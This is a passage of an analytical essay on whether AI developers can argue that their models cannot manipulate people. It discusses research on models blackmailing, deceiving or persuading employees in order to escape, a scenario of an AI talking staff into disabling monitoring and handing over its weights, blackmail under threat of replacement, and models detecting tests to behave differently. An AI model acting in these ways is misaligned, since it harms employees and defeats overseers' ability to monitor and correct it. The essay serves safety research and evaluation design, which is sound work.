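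### How a model could influence employees

Dassanayake and colleagues sort manipulation of employees into incentives, persuasion and deception, and expect real attempts to combine them.

A model might influence an employee by threatening to reveal a damaging secret, which it could learn from someone who confides in it or piece together from public information. It might also promise a large reward. Dassanayake and colleagues note that leading AI companies attract ambitious people, a few of whom might accept such an offer.

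Persuasion changes what an employee believes or values, so that he willingly furthers the model's goals. The arguments can appear sound, or they can exploit emotions and habits of thought. In one of the paper's examples, an employee becomes convinced that the AI deserves moral consideration and that the company's restrictions wrong it. He might then help it escape, sincerely believing he was doing right. Dassanayake and colleagues take no position on whether such beliefs would be true.

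A model can deceive an employee by lying or by leaving something out. For instance, a model that summarises safety tests could omit an awkward result. Employees' work is so technical that their colleagues may be unable to check the model's claims, and the model could use the intense competition between companies as an excuse for urgency.

The three kinds of influence probably work on different people. Someone who would never take a bribe may have a secret that exposes them to blackmail, and someone with neither weakness may care deeply about the welfare of AI systems. If each kind worked on a different 1 in 10,000 people, a group of 5,000 employees would include 1.5 susceptible people on average, with a 78% chance of at least one. Most persuasion experiments test only arguments, so they would miss people susceptible to threats or rewards.

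A model could also change a company's culture. In the paper's example, an AI that assists safety researchers gains credibility through useful work, then asks for wider access to speed up its research. When the researchers hesitate to switch off monitoring, it tells them that "Every day we delay could mean preventable suffering". Over many conversations, it adapts its arguments to each person and wins supporters who believe they are advancing safety, until someone gives it access to its own weights.

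The cultural route does not require an extremely susceptible employee, because even a modest average effect can matter when a model gradually influences a group. Suppose a committee of nine decides by majority whether to drop a safety test, and each member independently has a 40% chance of voting to drop it. The committee then has a 27% chance of dropping the test. If all nine consult an assistant that raises each member's chance to 45%, the committee's chance rises to 38%. A five-point shift would look harmless in a persuasion experiment, but here it makes losing the test about two-fifths more likely.

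### Whether an inability argument covered the models of 2025

Despite these scenarios, Dassanayake and colleagues thought in 2025 that existing systems were unlikely to be able to carry out advanced manipulation attacks. They concluded that safety cases for those systems could rely on this inability, but that later systems would need other arguments.

Besides direct tests of manipulation, Dassanayake and colleagues describe indirect evidence, in which a developer shows that the model lacks an ability that manipulation requires. They list three such abilities: awareness of its own situation, such as knowing who in the company has which access; strategic planning over many steps; and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. They consider this evidence weaker because it holds only if the list covers every way an attack could work. A model that understands people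 well but plans poorly might still succeed in a short conversation.

They also warned that abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, so their conclusion applied only to models of that time. One of the three abilities has visibly improved since. In July 2026 an agent tried and failed to get malicious code past an open-source project's maintainer, and after that a developer could no longer claim that models were unable to plan such an attempt.

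Dassanayake and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had not yet tested models that use manipulation to pursue a misaligned goal, such as disabling oversight. The nearest evidence came from simulations, and the paper cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of scenarios in which it faced replacement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

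In a newer simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at an AI company whose leaders had dismissed its concern about a safety result. The model then steered a hesitant employee towards taking the matter outside the company by giving her evidence and explaining her options, though it also warned her about the risk to her job. Another AI played the employee, and the researchers were searching for failures, so the case doesn't show how often this would happen or whether a real employee would have given in.

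These results concern what a model attempts. A model that has stopped attempting blackmail is safer, and this supports the argument that it is trustworthy. Arguing that it is unable to cause harm through blackmail would require evidence that blackmail fails against real employees.

### Whether GPT-4o favours risky research decisions

A small 2026 test examined whether GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would push people towards less cautious decisions about AI research. The model gave its opinion on 20 decisions, ten harmless and ten dangerous. The instructions had four versions. One described a persuasion study, one described a safety benchmark, one gave no context, and one said that the answer would help define European regulation. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user and a third judged the replies.

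In all four versions, the judge found at least one attempt to promote the less cautious choice on a dangerous decision. These attempts were more common when the model appeared to be in a test (*p* = 0.028). The tester had expected the opposite, which would have been a sign that the model was hiding its behaviour from evaluators. The tester suggested that the model might have been role-playing in the versions that described a test.

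The evidence is weak. Each version produced only 20 replies from a single run, the conversations lasted one turn, and the model judged copies of itself. The instructions also asked GPT-4o to say which decision it favoured, so the judge may have counted requested opinions as attempts to persuade. No human took part, so the test could not show whether a researcher would have followed the advice.

### What Anthropic's risk reports cover

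Anthropic's February 2026 report defines sabotage broadly enough to include manipulation of an organisation's decisions. It examines eight pathways to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models and copying weights to an outside server, but none of their titles refers to influence on Anthropic's own staff.

The closest case is "decision sabotage" in major governments, where a model shapes the information that reaches officials. Anthropic expects this to require careful choices about what to show officials and their advisers over many interactions. It is reassured mainly because it found no consistent goal that would lead Opus 4.6 to attempt this, which is again an argument from trustworthiness. It also notes that governments typically use its models less than Anthropic does, but this protection does not apply to its own employees. However, Anthropic can monitor a model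 much more closely when its own staff use it than when a government does.

Anthropic argues that the eight pathways, together with others that have similar causes and safeguards, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk, though it does not claim that its list is complete. thezvi objects to the similar argument in the August report, saying that showing a company has dealt with eight dangers it thought of provides little assurance about a danger it did not foresee. The pathways may partly cover influence on staff, since a model that persuaded an engineer to copy its weights would still have to get them past the company's security, though a persuaded employee could help with that step.

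Anthropic has also changed its overall rating of the risk from sabotage, which it called "very low but not negligible" in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August report was less favourable. According to thezvi, Anthropic's arguments pointed to "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain.

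Anthropic's safety argument depends partly on its staff, and the February report counts informal monitoring by employees during ordinary work among the safeguards. The company would also reconsider its assessment if fewer than 25 technical staff had a meaningful view of how a model behaved in a setting where one of the pathways applied. Relying on thousands of expert observers is sensible, but a model might influence the same people who would raise the alarm about it.

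thezvi doubts that the company would notice serious misbehaviour in time. He points out that Anthropic discovered three cases of its models hacking real websites during tests only after events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, the company has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of its most advanced agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Monitoring will probably catch hacking more easily than manipulation, because, as Dassanayake and colleagues point out, an attempt to steer a decision can look just like helpful advice.

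### Whether staff are more or less susceptible than the public

Employees of AI companies have several advantages over other users in resisting influence from a model. They know that a model can state falsehoods fluently, and many have read about models that deceive their testers. They work beside people who can tell them that an idea is absurd. Security rules limit what any one of them can do, and staff are more likely to investigate an odd message from a model than to ignore it.

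There is little direct evidence that technical knowledge protects people from AI influence. *Personalized to Persuade*, described earlier, found that knowing more about AI did not make people measurably harder to persuade, but its participants were ordinary users rather than engineers. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* has the impression that young, technically skilled men seldom become emotionally attached to chatbots, perhaps because they know how the models work or because they dislike the default writing style. The commenter also thinks that security experts and engineers would be the most useful recruits for an AI seeking power. The most useful recruits may therefore be among the least likely to become attached, but the evidence for this is one person's observation of online communities.

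Other features of the job could make staff more susceptible. They may use a model all day for years and come to trust it because much of its advice is good, but a long record of useful work is weak evidence about a model's goals. Suppose an engineer gives a model a 10% chance of being misaligned, and it then writes excellent code for six months. If a patient misaligned model would have written equally good code, the chance is still 10% by Bayes' rule, and an engineer who becomes more confident each month that the model is aligned is mistaking competence for good intentions.

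Attachment to a model and concern for AI welfare could also matter more among staff than among other users. Some users in the delusion study described earlier tried to preserve "their" chatbot against the company's wishes. An employee who wanted to do the same could have access to the model's weights. Staff may also own shares in the company, or have joined it because they expect AI to do great good. Either gives them a reason to welcome an argument that the model is safe and that delay is harmful.

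### The case of Blake Lemoine

People who do technical work on a chatbot can still become convinced that it has feelings. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing the company's language model LaMDA for discriminatory language. He came to believe that it was sentient and told Google, which reviewed and rejected his claim. He then published conversations with the model and told *The Washington Post* about his belief. He had also invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

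The case is evidence for both sides. Lemoine knew more about chatbots than almost any member of the public, and he risked and lost his job over what he took to be LaMDA's interests. But he did not persuade his colleagues, Google removed him within weeks of the disclosure, and no weights left the company. He also acted openly, and an employee who kept quiet would have been much harder to stop.

LaMDA had no known plan to recruit anyone, so the episode does not show what a model could achieve by trying. It also can't be used to estimate how often employees reach conclusions like Blake Lemoine's, because few people had used LaMDA as intensively as he had, and employees who reach similar conclusions may tell nobody.

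Staff are probably harder than the public to persuade with a bad argument or an obvious fraud, but possibly easier to persuade with an argument about the model's welfare or the benefits of moving faster. No study has measured either difference. If staff were a tenth as likely as other people to be susceptible, a group of 5,000 would still have a 5% chance of including at least one susceptible person, at the rate used above.

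### The argument that company leaders are the easiest targets

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the leaders of AI companies are the first and most obvious targets for a persuasive AI. They are likely to expect good outcomes from AI, since few people lead such companies without that expectation, and everyone tends to favour what they helped create. The essay suggests that this makes them far more susceptible than most people. Winning one over would also give the AI enormous leverage, because it could then hide vulnerabilities in model-written code that other companies run and reach almost a billion people through chat.

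In the replies, one commenter thinks that superhuman persuasion will come later than superhuman mathematics, because evolution has already made humans good at persuasion and because feedback is slow when training a model to persuade. He adds that language models already argue well enough to make him doubt this. Another points out that famous manipulators relied on drugs, power games and social pressure as well as words. In response to that, a commenter notes that an AI could use images and voices or recruit a charismatic person to help.

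A different commenter asks what an AI would do with a leader's support if it still needed people to run the economy, and how the result would differ from a chief executive imposing his own values. The thread's answer is that the AI would convince everyone that AI alignment was solved, speed up the deployment of robots, and take over once it no longer needed people. This plan would require persuading far more people than one leader.

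The argument depends heavily on leaders being unusually susceptible. If the world had ten such leaders, each with the one-in-10,000 rate used above, the chance that at least one was extremely susceptible would be 0.1%. For an even chance, the rate would have to be about one in 15, nearly 700 times higher. The essay gives plausible reasons for some difference but no evidence of one that large.

The concern is stronger if a model only has to encourage what a leader already plans to do. The research on flattered chief executives suggested that praise may do more to entrench a powerful person's plan than to change it. A leader who already believed that a model was safe would not have to be extremely susceptible to accept its reassurance, and might then release it sooner or give it wider access. Whether that led to harm would depend on whether the board, the safety staff and the engineers told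 to carry out the order were willing to refuse. Employees at the Kansas bank approved their chief executive's transfers rather than refuse.

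## Whether the inability argument can be repaired

Average effects cannot show that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe through a few people, but a developer could look for better evidence or make a weaker claim. To answer the objection from rare users, the developer would have to show that practically no user responds extremely strongly to the model (premise 1), that practically no user could do grave harm (premise 4), or that nobody fits both descriptions (premise 5).

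### Testing the people most likely to respond

An experiment on the general public spends most of its money on people who would never respond strongly. A developer could instead recruit people it expects to be susceptible, such as recovered scam victims or people who talk with chatbots for hours a day. Suppose such a group makes up 1% of users, and 3,000 of its members take part without a single strong response. By the rule of three, the rate within the group is below one in 1,000. The limit for all users is then

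(group's share of users × rate within the group) / (share of all strong responders who belong to the group)

| Share of all strong responders who belong to the group | Limit for all users |
|---|---|
| 1% (no more than chance) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 8% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 |

A questionnaire with a correlation of 0.25 would achieve the 8%. The developer can only guess the true share, because nobody has studied enough strong responders to know which groups they come from.

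Testing gives the most information when strong responders are concentrated in a small group. In the FINRA Foundation's 2013 survey, 11% of Americans had probably lost money to fraud. Even if every strong responder were among them, testing 3,000 fraud victims would only lower the limit to about one in 9,000. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to it. If half of all strong responders were among those users, the same 3,000 tests would lower the limit to about one in 330,000. But an ethics committee would be especially reluctant to approve testing a manipulative chatbot on people who are already attached to one.

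Participants would at least have to know that they were in a study, and any act requested of them would have to be harmless. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) describes an experiment on a Reddit debating forum that raised severe ethical concerns because users were not told about it, even though it avoided subjects such as terrorism. But consent could distort the results, because people who expect manipulation are more vigilant. A fraud victim who agreed to take part may resist an approach that would have worked on her at home.

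Testing professionals in their own field would be easier to justify, and it addresses premise 5 directly. A bank could have a chatbot recommend a suspicious but fictitious payment to the clerks who release payments, and a laboratory could have one tell virologists that an unsafe procedure was safe. Nobody would lose anything, and the act would closely resemble the one that critics fear. But employers would have to cooperate, and few professionals would be available. Even if 300 clerks all refused the payment, the true failure rate could still be one in 100.

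The test also has to bring out the model's full ability to manipulate. Developers usually train models not to manipulate people, so a failure may reflect that training rather than a lack of ability. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing a version trained only to follow instructions, or training the model further to bring out manipulation.

A developer could publish such results today for volunteers and professionals. In their paper on the lessons of social media, Li and colleagues ask AI providers to state which populations, configurations and follow-up periods their evidence covers. They also warn that poorly designed subgroup comparisons can mislead, which is a good reason to name the groups before the test. The developer should report each participant's change as well as the average.

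### Watching for rare effects after release

Drug regulators also keep looking for harms after approval, because trials can miss rare ones. One example is RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. According to the US public health agency CDC's page *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, 27 trials of several candidate vaccines recorded five cases of a bowel obstruction called intussusception among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 infants given a placebo. If the vaccines had no effect, at least five of the six cases would still fall in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time. The trials therefore gave no clear warning, though the vaccine's package insert listed the obstruction as a possible side effect.

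RotaShield went on sale in the United States in 1998. Doctors, parents and manufacturers can report suspected side effects to a national system called VAERS, which had received 15 reports of the obstruction by early July 1999. Such reports are hard to interpret because many cases go unreported and some would have happened without the vaccine. Relias Media's *Rotavirus Vaccine* puts the number of doses at 1.5 million and notes that 15 cases may be no more than the normal number. Iskander, Haber and colleagues (2004), in *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, considered the number higher than expected after allowing for underreporting. The pattern was also suspicious because VAERS had received only four such reports about other vaccines in the previous eight years, and most of the new cases came within a week of a dose.

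On 16 July, CDC recommended suspending the vaccine, and it checked the suspicion with two large studies. One compared 429 infants who had suffered the obstruction with 1,763 similar infants who had not had it. The other searched the records of 463,277 children. Three to seven days after the first dose, vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely as unvaccinated ones to have an obstruction in one study and 30 times as likely in the other. The estimated extra risk was between one in 5,000 and one in 11,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October.

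Larger trials help, but they can still miss rare harms. The Sentinel Initiative's *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination In U.S. Infants* reports that the trials of two successor vaccines involved more than 60,000 infants. The trials found no link with the obstruction, but according to an NEJM summary, monitoring after release found one to six extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants, which would be 0.6 to 3.6 extra cases among 60,000.

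A chatbot's developer has some advantages over vaccine regulators. It holds records of nearly every conversation, so it knows how many people used the model. It could also give a new model to a random half of its users and compare how often each half shows signs of psychosis or mania, which OpenAI found in 0.07% of weekly users. With 50 million people in each half, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting one extra case per 67,000 users, a far smaller effect than any experiment with paid volunteers could detect. False alarms would occur in both halves and mostly cancel out.

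The comparison with medicine fails in two ways. First, a vaccine affects an infant's bowel whether or not anyone is watching, but a misaligned model could avoid users who seem likely to complain, or behave well when it detects signs of monitoring. Second, regulators learn from repeated harm. By the end of 1999, VAERS had received 112 reports of bowel obstruction in infants given RotaShield, and reviewers or doctors had confirmed 98 of them. If the feared harm is an epidemic started by one persuaded technician, there may be no second case to learn from.

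Monitoring for a one-off catastrophe would therefore have to find failed attempts and lesser harms with the same cause. These may be harder to find than a bowel obstruction, which is sudden and easy to diagnose. Iskander and colleagues say that harms with a delayed or gradual onset are harder to investigate, and a model that spent months winning someone's trust would cause that kind of harm. Following users for months also requires sensitive records. Li and colleagues recommend getting consent, collecting as little data as possible and limiting how long it is kept, so that safety monitoring does not become unlimited surveillance.

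Monitoring after release can therefore test premise 1 for harms that happen many times, but it gives little information about premises 4 and 5. A developer could already publish the rates of such harms for each version of its model, the error rates of its detectors, and how long it takes to act on a complaint.

### Counting attempts instead of successes

FAR.AI, a research organisation, proposes measuring whether a model tries to persuade, whether or not it succeeds. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) defines an attempt as content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. It argues that an attempt that seems to fail in a test may still create doubt or influence vulnerable people whom the test left out. Counting attempts does not require finding those people or exposing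 anyone to the arguments.

In the test, researchers instruct a model to persuade a user of a statement. The user is another model, which starts out disagreeing, and a third model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The judge agreed with the majority of three human raters 84% of the time. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions about cake to calls for mass murder. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 most harmful statements, but refused every time the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts. Its safety training evidently covered requests for help with a crime much better than requests to persuade someone to commit one.

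Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the most harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90% of the time at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high one, so the result of a single test can depend heavily on a setting that users or developers may change.

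The same study included statements about undermining human control, such as that the user should give the model full access to a computer system. These come closest to what a misaligned model might aim for, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests on these statements and on conspiracy theories. But every model was following an instruction. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that this is very different from a model that hides its purpose and builds trust over time.

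Kowal and colleagues also question Google's conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro is no more effective at manipulation than its predecessor. In Google's data, the odds that a participant's view would flip had more than doubled on average, but the error bars were too wide to establish a difference. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the newer model is more effective. However, the larger Google study found that manipulative techniques in the chatbot's replies did not reliably predict how far people moved, so it is unsafe to infer effectiveness from willingness.

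A bigger problem is that a model may behave differently in tests than in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in every commercial family they tested. Because the experiment prompted the models to make this distinction, it doesn't show how often they think about it unprompted.

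Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made the model act covertly more often. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that some awareness may be unavoidable, because developers do not yet use models in many dangerous situations, so a model placed in one could reasonably suspect a test.

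Tests built from real conversations reduce this problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replacing the old model's last reply in past conversations with one written by the new model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones, and correctly classified nearly all conventional tests. Across about 20 kinds of bad behaviour, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5.

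The method works poorly for rare behaviour, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. At 100 million conversations a day, the same failure would occur about ten times daily. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that one behaviour was 21 times as common after release as forecast.

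They also excluded conversations by OpenAI's employees and by customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, where a model would be most likely to be used by a treasurer or a laboratory manager at work. A developer could partly fix this by replaying more conversations from well-placed or very trusting users, with their consent. But the simulation covers only one reply at a time, and a model could prepare an attempt over many replies.

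Counting attempts does not address premises 1, 4 or 5. Those premises could become irrelevant if the developer showed that the model never tries, but that would be a trustworthiness argument, not an inability argument. A developer could publish attempt rates at every setting it offers, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues suggest including forecasts in release documents and checking them afterwards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) already reports how often one model said it was in a test, and warns that a model may be aware of a test without saying so.

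### Limiting what one person can do

A developer could leave open how susceptible users are and show that no single person or small group could bring about the harm. This answers premise 4, and it weakens premise 5 because fewer users would count as well placed. Separation of duties already works this way, and institutions can check it without experimenting on anyone's beliefs.

The developer would first have to list the harmful acts that a person could commit, then show how many people each act requires. Most of the risk would come from the acts that require the fewest people. Suppose the list has 40 acts, of which 38 need two people's independent approval and two need only one person, and a model has a one-in-100,000 chance of winning over any particular person. The chance of getting at least one of the 38 approved is about four in a billion. The chance for the other two is about two in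 100,000, or roughly 5,000 times higher. An act missing from the list could pose an even greater risk.

The developer would then have to show that staff follow the rules in practice. At Heartland Tri-State Bank, employees approved their chief executive's transfers even though examiners had found the controls adequate. An unannounced drill would be a more demanding check. A senior person would make an improper request, and auditors would record whether anyone approved it. If staff stopped all 100 such requests, up to 3% of future ones might still get through, but that limit would be far more informative than a written policy.

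A developer can impose these rules on its own staff, but it has no authority over banks, laboratories or volunteer software projects. It could restrict which customers receive its most capable models, but that would not cover a person who uses the ordinary chatbot at home and has access to a laboratory freezer at work. The list also goes out of date as models improve and need help from fewer people.

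Even so, this repair needs the least new science. A developer could publish how many employees can, acting alone, copy a model's weights, change its training data or release the model, and how many drills failed. If the details would help attackers, an outside auditor could confirm them instead.

### Narrowing the claim or giving it up

The existing evidence does support a smaller claim. A developer could say that its model cannot cause harms that require changing the minds of a large share of a population. Average effects are good evidence about such harms, and the claim could stand even if premises 1, 4 and 5 were all true.

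The developer would then need another argument to address the harms one person could cause. If Google, for example, limited its inability claim about manipulation to mass influence, it would have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

A control argument is one possible repair. For a model used inside a company, Dassanayake and colleagues propose combining three kinds of protection. Detection flags conversations that look like manipulation. Disruption controls what information passes between the model and employees, and how it is presented. Fortification strengthens people and technical systems against attempts that get through. Researchers could test the combined protections by having a model attack them. Much of this would be difficult with the public, since a developer cannot rearrange a billion users' work or train them to resist manipulation.

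The alternative is to argue that the model would not try. Dassanayake and colleagues consider current methods largely insufficient to show this. Evaluators can put a model in tempting situations and see whether it misbehaves, but a model that recognises the test may behave well only during it. Records showing that the model consistently rejected deception during training may add some confidence, but they cannot prove that it will reject deception after release.

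A developer could still publish an honest safety case today. It could argue that its model is unable to influence people on a mass scale, rely on tested access limits to address the risk from influence over its own staff, and rely on monitoring to protect the public. It could also state how much risk each of these leaves open. To test the monitoring, it could hide simulated manipulative conversations among real ones and report how many its detectors and reviewers missed. OpenAI published no such error rates with its estimates of how many ChatGPT users were in distress.
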